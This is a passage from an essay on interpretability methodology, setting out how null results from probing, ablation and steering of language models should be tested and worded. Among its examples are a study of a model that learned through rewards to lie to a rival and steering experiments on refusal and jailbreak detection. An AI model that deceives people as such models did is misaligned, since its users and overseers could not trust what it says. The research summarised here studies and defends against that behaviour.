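A check that takes less compute is to measure how much the edit changed the activations. Deleting a direction v of length 1 from the activations h removes an amount |h·v|, called the realised edit. If the activations extend 6 units along one such direction and 0.2 units along another, deleting the first is an edit thirty times as large. Researchers who report only that they normalised their directions leave this difference out. Even a large realised edit may not remove a property completely, because the property may also lie along other directions. Training a new probe on the edited activations tests this more directly.

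### Backup heads and self-repair

Behaviour can also continue after a component is completely removed. The best-known case involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", a model should continue with "Anna". In the language model GPT-2 Small, a few "name mover" heads copy that name to the output. When researchers ablated these heads, later heads that had contributed little, now known as backup heads, began to copy the name instead.

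McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar with whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output raises the score of the model's top answer. The ablation effect is how much that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of their input. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 led layer 20 to contribute more.

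Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the score of the correct token − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, removing it should lower the score by 0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, the 0.3 difference is self-repair. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on the tokens where they contributed most. The repair was usually partial and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

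Some of this happens without any backup. Just before the output, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains gets amplified:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21 even though no other component has compensated. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, a figure they treat as a rough guide. For one head they examined closely, S/S′ was above 1 on 91 percent of tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and on every token when they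 set the output to zero. They recommend either freezing S at its original value or avoiding zero ablation. Freezing S is also a simple way to test a null result for repair.

Another part of self-repair comes from later components that partly cancel the head's effect. If a head adds 1 to the score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the cancellation, so the score falls by only 0.3. This small ablation effect is accurate, because 0.3 is the head's net contribution after the neuron's response. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured this effect in the name-moving task by ablating all three name mover heads in GPT-2 Small and dividing the change in each later component's contribution by the total change. Two heads that normally lower the name's score accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair.

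To test for a backup, a researcher can ablate the component alone, record which later components contribute more than before, and then ablate those together with it. Recording these changes narrows the search, since GPT-2 Small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million triples. Suppose removing head A lowers the score by 0.1, removing head B does nothing, and removing both lowers it by 1.5. Then B was compensating for the loss of A, and the null result for A was misleading. Removing two heads generally does more damage than removing one, so the researcher also needs to ablate random pairs from the same layers for comparison. If the joint ablation changes nothing either, those particular backups do not explain the null result.

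The group of disabled heads has to include heads from the right layers. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which studies how language models recover from corrupted text, disables random groups of 4, 6 or all 8 heads within a single layer. This can reveal redundancy inside that layer but would miss a backup in a later one, where McGrath and colleagues found theirs. The heads are also only partly disabled, because they spread their attention evenly over the preceding tokens and still pass on an average of what those tokens contain.

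An error in calculating the direct effect can look like self-repair. Reblitz-Richardson came across such an error with OLMo-3, which normalises the output of each block before adding it to the residual stream. A calculation that left out this step put the components' combined contribution to the refusal direction at 3.05 times its true value. With an error of that size, a head that contributes 0.5 appears to contribute 1.5, and an ablation that lowers the score by 0.5 appears to have been two-thirds repaired. Reblitz-Richardson checked the calculation by adding up the contributions of all the components and comparing the sum with the actual total. After the correction, the ratio of the sum to the total was 0.9999.

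Rushing and Nanda point out that partial self-repair rarely makes an important head look unimportant, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Misleading null results are a risk mainly in borderline cases and on narrow tasks where repair may be complete. They also ask whether a fully repaired head is irrelevant or is important but compensated for. I think this depends on what the researcher wants to know. The head is irrelevant to predicting what happens when someone removes it, but it may be essential to explaining how the unedited model reaches its answer.

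### Editing too late

An edit at one layer can affect only later computation. Reblitz-Richardson tried several layers for the patch that removes harmful content from a request and so avoids the ceiling effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, the patch had almost no effect at layer 16, the program's usual measurement layer, but it had clear effects at earlier layers, with confidence intervals that excluded zero.

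| Layer patched in Llama | Change in refusal |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.12 |
| 12 | −0.11 |
| 14 | −0.20 |
| 16 | −0.014 |

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama's refusal is determined before layer 16. In OLMo-3, the patch still had a large effect at that layer (−0.62), so its refusal is determined later.

Reblitz-Richardson also withdrew a claim based on the late measurement, that Llama's refusal was easy to switch on and hard to switch off. Each model had been given a score, positive if refusal responded more to adding harmful content and negative if it responded more to removing it. At layer 16, Llama scored +0.82 and OLMo-3 scored −0.20, with a 95 percent interval for the difference from 0.16 to 1.61. At layer 12, the scores were −0.28 and −0.54. The remaining difference of 0.26 has no confidence interval, so the two models may still differ a little.

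The exact sizes in the table may be unreliable, because a full rerun at layer 12 gave −0.57, five times the value from the sweep. Reblitz-Richardson treats these as two separate measurements that support the same conclusion. Both indicate that the patch works at layer 12, but I would not conclude much from the differences between layers 8, 12 and 14.

The repair test is to repeat the intervention at every layer, but a researcher who tries 32 layers and reports the one with the largest effect will often find something by chance. *What Would Falsify It?* therefore forbids choosing the layer by the outcome of the intervention. It instead chose the layer where a held-out direction recovered the property best, which was layer 2 or 3 in the models for which it gives the layer. The paper acknowledges that this method finds where the property is most literally encoded, which may not be where the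 model uses it. A researcher can avoid both problems by running the sweep on development data, fixing the layer, and testing it on new examples. Alternatively, she can compare the largest real effect with the largest control effect, as in the randomisation tests described earlier.

### A direction fitted to scrambled labels

A result is also null when an intervention changes something, but no more than its control does. *What Would Falsify It?* is mostly about results of this kind. It examines whether a language model's explanation of its answer draws on whatever caused the answer. To create a known cause, the study added a sentence to 2,116 multiple-choice questions, stating that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue raised the rate at which models gave that option by 68 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 64 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65 for Qwen3-8B. When the models explained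 their answers, they credited the expert in 1.75, 0.43 and 6.43 percent of cases, respectively.

A model that doesn't mention the cue could still have used it to produce its explanation. The study tested for such use in three ways, and each initially gave an encouraging result.

The study started by ranking the components that were active during the explanation. On one subset of questions, the top components had 2.42 times as much effect as random ones from the same layers. On an independent subset, the ratio was 1.85, below the required 2.0, and the effect was also too small relative to its spread. The method can succeed when the effect is large. In earlier work with a different cue, 24 of 476 components recovered 91 percent of the cue's effect on the answer itself.

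Next, the study patched activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage, which shifted the model's predictions by 0.194. But activations from a run with a different cue shifted them by 0.189. Almost any foreign activations would have had a similar effect, so the shift was not evidence that the patched activations carried information about the cue. In a cleaner version that kept the prompts the same length, the difference between the effects of the two sets of activations was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

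The third method fit a direction that recovers which option the cue had named. Its R² on held-out questions was between 0.94 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The study then edited the activations at the last token before the answer, either erasing the component along this direction or swapping it for the value it has under a different cue. It measured how much each edit shifted the model's predictions just before the explanation, on a scale where 1 is the shift from actually changing the cue.

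There were two controls. One was a random direction with the same covariance as the activations, like Reblitz-Richardson's matched null. The other was fitted the same way as the real direction, but with scrambled cue labels. The second control is usually harder to beat because it comes from the same differences between activations, so it keeps whatever the fitting picks up that has nothing to do with the cue's identity.

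| Model | Clearest effect of the cue direction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | No detectable effect from erasing or swapping |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0001 (swap) | Detectable but negligible, and not specific to the cue |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0028 (erasure) | Scrambled-label directions gave 61 to 76 percent of the effect |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0005 (swap) | Beat both controls, with a much larger edit |

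Llama-3.2-3B was the strongest case. Erasing the cue direction had a larger effect than erasing the random direction in all three repetitions, so a study with only that control would have reported a positive result. But erasing the scrambled-label direction reproduced most of the effect, and the study required it to reproduce reliably less than half. Edit size does not explain this, because the median edit along the scrambled-label direction was 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the edit along the cue direction.

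Scrambling the labels also changed which options were compared with each other, so the control differs from the real direction in more than the cue's identity. The 50 percent threshold could also have been set differently, and some of the remaining 24 to 39 percent of the effect could come from the cue. Even so, the control shows that the full 0.0028 can't be treated as evidence that the explanation used the cue.

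The study added the fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, after the first three. Swapping the cue direction had a small effect (interval 0.0002 to 0.00075) that beat both controls in every repetition and met all the criteria the study had fixed in advance. But this swap changed the activations nearly three times as much as swapping the scrambled direction, and about twelve times as much as swapping the random one. One would expect a larger edit to have a larger effect whatever the direction means. With erasure, the edits were about equal in size, and the effect was −0.0006, which was indistinguishable from zero.

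The design is also ambiguous because the study changed the cue while holding the answer fixed, which altered both the option the expert had named and whether the expert agreed with the answer. The study reports the pass alongside these problems and leaves the criteria unchanged. That seems right, since changing them after seeing which model passed would undermine the other results. A new experiment could settle the question of size by making the edits equal in size from the start.

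I also hesitate to read much into the failures. Each edit changed one direction at a single token in a single layer, while the sentence about the expert stayed in the prompt. Later layers could still get the cue from that sentence, so the edit may not have blocked the main path by which the cue affects the output. Backup heads create the same problem, except that here the prompt supplies the missing information.

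The study also checked whether the written explanations changed, and nearly all of them stayed the same. For Qwen3-1.7B, 1,126 of 1,164 comparisons in the first repetition gave an effect of exactly zero. But the models always chose the most probable next token, so a small shift in the probabilities leaves the text identical unless it changes which token is most probable. A deliberately large edit had changed the text, which proves that the intervention was connected to the output but is weak evidence that the smaller edits could have altered the text.

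### The gap between decoding and steering

Steering adds a further complication, because the best direction for reading a property may be a poor one for changing it. Suppose a concept raises one feature of the activations, x₁, by 1 and leaves a second feature, x₂, alone. Both features also vary for unrelated reasons, each with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best linear probe computes

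x₁ − 0.9x₂

because subtracting x₂ cancels 81 percent of the unrelated variance in x₁. But a researcher who steers along the probe's direction pushes x₂ down by 0.9 for every unit she adds to x₁, although the concept has nothing to do with x₂. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept points along x₁ alone.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three instruction-tuned models from different families. They built a series of directions that runs from a discriminant like the one above to the plain difference in averages. For a fair comparison, they adjusted the strength of each direction until it disturbed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best probe was not the best steering direction in any of the three models. In a sweep over ten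 layers, the best steering direction matched the best probe or lay closer to the difference in averages in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

When steering along a probe's weights fails, the researcher should try the difference in averages at a comparable level of side effects. Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from a formula, so ordinary trained probes may behave somewhat differently. They also found that the exact best steering direction was unstable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the difference in averages by 27 to 56 percent, but the advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matched texts for probing and steering.

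*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports a steering intervention that failed after passing several checks. Quirke gave Qwen2.5-7B problems of the form (a + b) × c and (a − b) × c, and took the average difference between the activations for the two operations as a direction. The operation was easy to decode along this direction. If the direction also controlled the computation, adding it should make the model subtract where the prompt asks it to add, so that it answers 15 instead of 27 for (7 + 2) × 3.

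Before testing whether steering made the model give the other operation's answer, Quirke required the experiment to pass four validity gates. The model had to solve enough of the problems without steering, and changing the operation in the prompt had to change the answer as expected. At least one steering strength also had to leave answers intact when the direction matched the operation already in the prompt, and that same strength had to have a measurable effect on the output. All four gates passed. In each direction, the model gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials, which puts the true rate below 10.9 percent with 95 percent confidence. Quirke had decided in advance to look for an effect of 30 percent. The result was the same for a second form of problem, (a ± b) + c.

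This rules out a large effect of that direction at that layer, at least where the steering wasn't too weak. Steering the multiplication problems one way barely changed anything, so the 0 out of 32 there is much weaker evidence than the result from steering the other way. Quirke also had no positive control to show that an edit at that layer can change which operation the model performs.

The positive controls that Quirke did run suggest why this matters. In the first, adding an average activation taken from worked examples of a task raised the model's success from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task unclear. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, success stayed at zero with the same vector. The arithmetic problems state their operation explicitly, so they resemble the case where the vector had no effect. In the second control, Quirke trained three small transformers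 on addition and subtraction and found a state that could override the instruction in only one of them. Steering in that model raised the rate of overridden answers from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest random control. This shows that such a state can exist and that the method can detect it, but not that a similar state exists in Qwen.

The same paper includes a case where the general effect of a patch hides any effect specific to the operation. Quirke found an attention head in Qwen that contributes to problems about adding and subtracting times, and patched its activations from addition problems into subtraction problems. The log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when the patch came from another subtraction problem, so the first increase doesn't show that the patch transferred addition. The patch carried over a good deal of general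 context, and any signal specific to addition was too small to distinguish from it.

Counting changed answers can mislead in the other direction too. Reblitz-Richardson steered Llama-3.1-8B along a direction for harmfulness and found that none of 100 replies switched between complying and refusing. But the steering consistently moved the margin between the two toward the safe side. Random directions of the same length pushed the margins toward zero and flipped many replies whose margins had been small. A researcher who counted only flips would have concluded that the harmfulness direction did nothing and that the random ones mattered.

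An audit of a steering experiment should first check that the steering changed the model's internal state or its output. If it changed neither, the experiment supports no causal conclusion, because it never tested how the model responds to an effective intervention. The random controls need the same check, since it is easy to outperform a control that had no effect. Quirke applied this rule to an attempt to repeat the arithmetic experiment on Llama. The setup failed its checks before any steering took place, so Quirke counted the run neither for nor against the result on Qwen.

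## What the tests support when taken together

Quirke's null result on Qwen came after four gates, each of which checked an assumption behind the steering experiment. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that every experiment rests on such assumptions, so a failed prediction refutes only the combination of the hypothesis and those assumptions. The researcher can't determine by logic alone which of them to give up.

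A probe will very probably beat its baseline if the model represents the property, the probe can learn it, the layer is right and the sample is large enough. If the probe scores at chance, at least one of those four conditions is probably false. To conclude that the model lacks the property, a researcher needs separate evidence that the other three hold. A chain of tests provides that evidence by checking the assumptions one at a time.

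*A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) measured how well language models recover the original names in decompiled programs. A released draft reported recovery no better than chance because it assumed too high a baseline. It had set the baseline by comparing the true names in one item with the true names in others, but names that a model makes up are less similar to everything. The correct chance level was 0.074 lower, and recovery was above it.

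An ablation in the same study was supposed to break the links between where a program sets a value and where it uses that value, but the substitution was consistent and one-to-one, so every link survived. With a working ablation, one of the paper's claims held up and another did not. A researcher looking for a faulty assumption can't know beforehand whether finding it will help her hypothesis.

Duhem's problem also arises when two methods disagree. Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion V4 — Alternative Exclusion*, part of a set of standards for interpretability claims, describes a project in which a classifier based on a model's weights and a method based on causal effects identified almost entirely different components. Either method could be wrong, or both could be right about different properties. The existing results fit all three explanations, so the criterion calls for a further experiment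 to compare how well each set of components matches the model's causal structure.

### Tests that could have failed

The biophysicist John Platt recommended this kind of experiment in a 1964 article in *Science*. His method, which he called strong inference, is to list the rival hypotheses, find an experiment whose possible outcomes would each exclude at least one of them, run it, and repeat with the remaining hypotheses.

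*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) does this with the rescaling that can pass for self-repair after an ablation. The study works out what would happen if rescaling were the whole story. Every score would change by the same factor g, so a component with effect E before the ablation would have effect gE afterwards. Three predictions follow:

- The effect can't change sign.
- If g is above 1, a component that worked against the answer will work against it a little more.
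- Rescaling can account for a change of at most |1 − g| × |E|.

Suppose the effect E is −0.2 and the scaling factor g is 1.02. Rescaling alone would give −0.204. If the effect becomes +0.1 instead, rescaling can't explain the change, since rescaling would have moved the effect by only 0.004, and in the opposite direction.

Under the philosopher Deborah Mayo's severity requirement, an explanation that passes a test gains support against a rival only if it would probably have failed had the rival been true. Many natural follow-ups don't meet this standard. For example, suppose a probe with a true accuracy of 0.55 scores no better than chance on 400 items. The researcher suspects that her sample was too small and repeats the test on 440 new items. Even if she is right, she will get another null result about 45 percent of the time, so a second null result is only weak evidence against her suspicion.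 She would need about 1,050 items to reduce that chance to 10 percent.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a series of passed tests can support a conclusion. In an invented example, a researcher gets a null result and assigns a probability of 0.30 to the property being absent. She divides the rest among a bad instrument (0.25), low power (0.20), the wrong site (0.15) and an explanation she hasn't thought of (0.10).

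She then runs one test for each of the three named rivals. A test passes if it finds no sign of its rival. Each test detects its rival 90 percent of the time when that rival is true, and passes 95 percent of the time otherwise. After each test, she multiplies every weight by the probability of a pass under that explanation, then divides by the total so the weights add up to 1 again.

| Explanation | Before testing | Instrument test passes | Power test passes | Site test passes |
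|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property absent | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Bad instrument | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Low power | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Wrong site | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Unlisted rival | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The probability of absence ends at about 0.65, but that of the unlisted rival has more than doubled, to about 0.22. No test targeted that rival, so its probability rose in the same proportion as that of absence, and absence is still three times as likely. Perfect tests of the three named rivals would raise the probability of absence only to 0.75. If each test detected its rival only half the time, three passes would leave it at 0.42.

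The starting weights are judgement calls, and the weight for the unlisted rival is the hardest to defend. If the researcher had set it at 0.20 and taken the extra weight from the named rivals, the final weight for absence would have been 0.54.

*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a rival explanation that few researchers would list. The study steered models that were choosing between two options in simple games. At high strengths, steering pushed the models toward one of the answer labels, whatever that label stood for, and flipped the decision in 78 to 99 percent of cases. Random directions of the same length flipped it in 10 to 30 percent of cases.

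Careful researchers swap the labels on half the items so that a preference for one label can't distort the result. Steering that pushes towards one label then favours each option equally often, so its average effect on the choice is zero. The study calls this a "fake null". All three tests in the worked example could pass, because the steering works, the sample may be large and the layer may be right.

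### Tests that share a fault

The worked example also assumes that errors in the tests are independent, but the tests often share labels, saved activations and scoring code. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a bug that makes all three tests pass regardless of which explanation is true. The final probability of absence is then 0.57 instead of 0.65, and the combined probability of the three named rivals is 0.24 instead of 0.14. A fourth test run on the same code would not help with the bug.

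*One Axis, No Brake* (2026) tested one possible explanation for its null result by changing only the steering direction. The study tried to steer language models to resist harmful pressure from their peers without also rejecting helpful input, but the two responses moved together. The first direction was a difference between average activations, and the second was built from 64 features of a sparse autoencoder. The two directions were clearly different, with cosines between 0.31 and 0.54, but the null result was the same.

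This makes it less likely that a bad direction explains the null result. The study deliberately changed nothing else, so a fault in the outcome measure or in the scale of strengths would have affected both versions. A replication by another group with its own labels and code would test more of these shared assumptions at once.

### Two error rates

A researcher who will claim absence only if every test rejects its rival can run each test at the 5 percent level without correcting for the number of tests. If the claim is wrong because one of the listed rivals is true, that rival's own test must have rejected it by mistake. This happens at most 5 percent of the time, however many other tests there are.

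Requiring every test to succeed lowers statistical power. If four independent tests each have 80 percent power, all four succeed only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). For the whole chain to have 80 percent power, each test needs about 95 percent, which requires roughly 60 percent more data per test.

Positive claims can have the same structure. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, tested whether small code-writing models repair failed programs better when they get information about the error. The models had to do better with this information than with no feedback, and better than with a placebo that had the same form but no relevant content. On 40 hard tasks, the models passed the public tests for 10 with the real information and for 12 with the placebo. İşcan therefore did not claim that the content helped, but noted that the result doesn't show the two are equivalent.

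A long list of requirements can make failure likely even when an effect is real. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* required 27 criteria to pass in each of two analyses for each of two hypotheses. If a real effect had a 95 percent chance of meeting each criterion, and the criteria were independent, it would meet all 27 in one analysis only 25 percent of the time. Failing such a rule is normally weak evidence against an effect, but here only 19 of the 108 evaluations passed, so the rule's strictness doesn't explain the result.

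The other error rate applies when a single success is enough to conclude that the effect exists. Suppose the effect is absent and the researcher tries five independent repairs, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one appears to rescue the effect is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. With 14 repairs, the chance exceeds 50 percent. Testing each of the five repairs at a 1 percent false-positive rate keeps the combined chance just below 5 percent.

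Whether a result needs correcting for multiple tests can depend on the claim being made. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model's stories towards or away from social events at six strengths. At one strength, the 95 percent intervals for both directions excluded zero, but after a correction for multiple tests both p-values were 0.0549. The correction is needed to claim that steering works in at least one direction, but it would not have been needed to claim that steering works in both if the researchers had chosen that strength in advance. Choosing the best of the six strengths afterwards would call for a correction across strengths, which the study did not make. It treats the full set of strengths as descriptive.

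### A null result rescued and then undone

*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed that models have a direction for harmfulness distinct from the one for refusal, so a model can judge an instruction harmless and still refuse it. Reblitz-Richardson at first found no sign that models use the harmfulness direction. This finding was based on the size of the difference between average activations, which was 0.44 to 0.49 of the activations' length. But the size of that difference does not show whether a model uses the direction, so the null result was invalid.

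A better readout appeared to reverse the null result, and a researcher hoping for an effect could have stopped testing there. This readout counted the replies that switched between complying and refusing when Reblitz-Richardson steered the models along the direction. In Qwen2.5-14B, 33 percent switched, and in Llama-3.1-8B, 23 percent did.

The experiment had no random directions for comparison. Reblitz-Richardson added 20 of them in the Llama steering experiment described earlier, where the harmfulness direction flipped no replies. The 95th percentile of the random directions' flip rates was 61 percent at one strength and 83 percent at twice that. The number of flips was therefore not specific to harmfulness. The 23 percent result did not reproduce, though Reblitz-Richardson did not re-test Qwen.

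Using 20 random directions in the control matters because a single random direction can have an effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, the single random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.6 points at one strength and 7.8 at another.

The failed rescue doesn't restore the original null result, which was invalid for a different reason. There is also a hint of a real effect, because only the harmfulness direction moved the margins between complying and refusing further towards the safe side, by 2.1 and 2.6 on average from a starting value of −1.8. The effect looks specific to that direction, but the original readout was the count of flips, so the margin shift is best treated as a hypothesis to test on new data. The experiments haven't established whether Llama uses the direction.

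### Deciding in advance

Preregistration means writing down the tests and the criteria for passing them before seeing the results. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, preregistered its tests separately for each model. The researchers fixed the data split, the layers, the method for computing the direction, and six predictions, each with a numerical threshold, in a document committed to version control. They then tested each prediction once on the held-out data, and the paper reports the predictions that failed.

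*Does the way we write a theory change the program* lets outsiders check the order of its events. It sealed the plan with public timestamps, then took its random assignments from a value that a government randomness service published afterward, so nobody could have known the assignments when writing the plan.

Researchers still change their plans when something goes wrong. Reblitz-Richardson's programme has public, dated amendments, many of which record a fault that a control caught. Readers can see what changed and when, and judge whether the researcher already knew which conclusion the change would favour.

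Researchers also need to try repairs on data kept separate from the final test. *What Would Falsify It?*, the study of self-explanation, divided its items into three sets, one for developing methods, one for settling choices such as the layer, and one for a single final analysis. A method could be replaced after failing in development but not after failing on the final set. The paper's reason is that a "sequence of estimators each abandoned on failure is a search", so an eventual success is not evidence. For the same reason, the study ruled out repeatedly raising the strength of its edits until the model's text changed. İşcan similarly treats a finding from the discovery phase as a claim only after new random seeds and newly generated programs confirm it.

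The order of the tests matters because failing one can make another meaningless. A power calculation is of little use if the instrument can't detect the effect, so the positive control should come before the large sample. *What Would Falsify It?* fixed its order in advance, starting with data integrity, then the comparison with controls inside the model, then the written explanation. It did not allow success at one stage to make up for failure at another.

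Checking the instrument early also makes it harder to blame the instrument for a null result later. Before measuring its main effect, *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, confirmed that its scoring method rejected all 12 cases it should reject and made no false rejections. Two of the raw p-values were 0.017 and 0.019, but none of the four comparisons was significant after a correction for related items. The researchers point out that the same data could have supported a positive report if they had skipped the control and the correction.

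A stopping rule sets when to end the chain and what to report at that point. Without one, a researcher who wants an effect can keep making repairs until it appears, and one who wants a null result can stop as soon as a few tests have passed. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), one of 15 experimental conditions crashed, and four reruns failed despite three fixes. Before the last attempt, the researchers had committed to recording the condition as missing if it failed again, and they did. The equivalent in an interpretability chain is to set the maximum number of repairs in advance and agree that a positive control that never passes makes the result inconclusive.

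### Combining tests with e-values

When a researcher can't say in advance how many tests she will run, e-values offer a way to keep the error rate under control. POPPER, the system of language-model agents that Huang and colleagues built, uses them to decide when to stop. It turns each p-value into an e-value with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. With κ = 1/2 this becomes e = 1/(2√p), which reproduces the figures in the ZAP70 example if the round without a p-value counts as p = 1. The system multiplies the e-values and rejects the null hypothesis once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the false positive rate it allows.

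Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.02. Their e-values are 2.24, 1.58 and 3.54, which multiply to 12.5. This is less than the 20 needed at the 5 percent level, but enough for the 10 percent level that Huang and colleagues used in their experiments. A test with p = 1 has an e-value of 0.5, so each uninformative test of this kind halves the product.

Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, would give about 0.005 for the same three tests. It assumes the tests are independent and their number was fixed in advance, but POPPER's agents choose each test after seeing the previous results and may stop at any point. Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on scrambled data, where every positive result is false, with α set at 10 percent. Fisher's method gave false positives in 17 to 31 percent of cases, and POPPER in 8 to 10 percent.

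POPPER is difficult to use for claims of absence because its null hypothesis is that there is no effect. A product below the threshold means only that the system hasn't rejected that hypothesis. On three collections of hypotheses that the researchers had reason to consider true, POPPER validated between 58 and 64 percent, so more than a third would have looked like null results.

The tests can support the absence of an effect only if the null hypothesis is that the effect exceeds a stated bound. Each p-value then comes from an equivalence test on new data and is converted to an e-value. A large product of these e-values is evidence that the effect is smaller than the bound. This works well for repeated measurements of one effect at one site.

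It works less well for a whole chain, because POPPER also requires that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of each test is true too. Suppose the main null hypothesis is that a property affects the model's output by more than 5 points somewhere in the network. This could be true even if ablating the property at layer 12 has a small effect, so a small effect there isn't evidence against it. When Huang and colleagues removed the component that checks whether each test is relevant, the false positive rate rose to 30 percent or more on two of the three collections. Checks of the instrument don't measure the effect, so they contribute no e-value.

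### How strongly to word the conclusion

What a researcher can claim depends on which tests she has run.

| Wording | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "Not established" | A null result, even if the positive control failed or is missing |
| "Not detected by this method at this site" | A positive control that passed at the same site with a similar amount of data |
| "Not detected, with 80 percent power for an effect of size d" | A power calculation for the full analysis as well |
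| "Smaller than d under these conditions" | An equivalence test that rejects effects of size d or more, and tests of the other rivals across the stated sites, prompts and models |

Even a precise bound can mislead if the conditions are left out. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested whether steering would make models tell the truth to a rival they otherwise lie to. In a model that had learned to lie through rewards, none of 1,000 answers was truthful at each of four steering strengths, which limits the underlying rate of truthful answers to 0.3 percent at each strength. But training had already reduced that rate to zero, so weak steering was unlikely to change an answer.

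A second model, which lied only because it was instructed to, answered truthfully about 20 percent of the time without steering and between 21.4 and 22.6 percent of the time with steering, over an eightfold range of strengths. The uncertainty is larger, about 2.6 points either way at each strength, but this model's rate had more room to change. Both results cover only small edits, at most 8.6 percent of the typical length of the activations.

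Reblitz-Richardson attaches a number to every null result, which is good practice, but one of these statements is easy to misread. He reports "no coupling detectable above" a cosine of 0.10 between the directions for refusal and moral judgement. The 0.10 is the measured value, and by the study's own rule only a cosine above about 0.46 would have counted as coupling. Reporting both numbers would be clearer.

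*Lagged Coupling* (2026) limits its conclusion differently. It found no effect from steering models along the direction a probe had identified. It presents this as a test of the assumption that a direction that works for probing also works for steering, and does not claim that steering is impossible. This limit is sensible because Sadeghi and Becker found that the best directions for probing and steering usually differ.

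Mechanistic Validity asks researchers to list the rival explanations they considered, give the evidence against each, and say which remain open. Readers can then look for rivals missing from the list, which the researchers can't do themselves.

One objection to these tests is that null results receive more scrutiny than positive ones. A researcher may publish an effect she expected as soon as she finds it, but look for faults in the experiment if she doesn't. Each repair is then another chance to find the effect, while false positives get no similar recheck. In the harmfulness case, a null result was overturned on the basis of flip counts before anyone had compared them with the counts for random directions.

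Positive results often shrink when they do undergo the same tests, but some survive. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, a significant result disappeared after a final review found that the software had been silently cutting off outputs. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared its steering effects with those of random directions of the same length, directions fitted to shuffled labels, and directions that disrupted unrelated prompts just as much. The average steering effect was 0.124, and all three controls stayed near zero.

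Null results can also receive less scrutiny than positive ones. Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, used an AI system to test 141 hypotheses about models of gene expression. About 27 passed their main control, and fewer than 15 passed the strictest one. But the system was designed to drop unsuccessful lines of inquiry early, so some of its null results may have had too little scrutiny.

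Researchers can reasonably word null results more cautiously than positive ones, because one well-controlled success at one layer shows that an effect exists, while a claim of absence also covers every place and form they didn't test. Positive results still need controls as strict as those for null results. A researcher can avoid applying weaker ones by committing to the same controls before she knows which kind of result she has.

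## Two research questions followed through their null results

A chain of tests can also span multiple studies, when one group checks a rival explanation that another left open. This has happened with two questions: whether sparse autoencoders make better probes, and whether a language model can report a concept that researchers have injected into its activations.

### Do sparse autoencoders make better probes?

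If a sparse autoencoder's features match the concepts the model uses, a probe that uses only a few of them should not rely on accidental patterns in the training data. It should therefore generalize better to unfamiliar data than a dense probe, which uses the activations directly.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of this idea. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks absent from the training data. Both sets contained decoys that looked harmful but weren't, such as an instruction to count the words in a dangerous request.

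The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes that used a single feature couldn't fit even the training data. A probe with about 20 features did well on the training data and on similar prompts but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where Smith and colleagues had expected it to have an advantage.

The dense probe scored 0.999, so no other probe could have beaten it by a measurable amount. The experiment could show only a tie or a loss for the autoencoder, which makes the size of the loss the only informative result.

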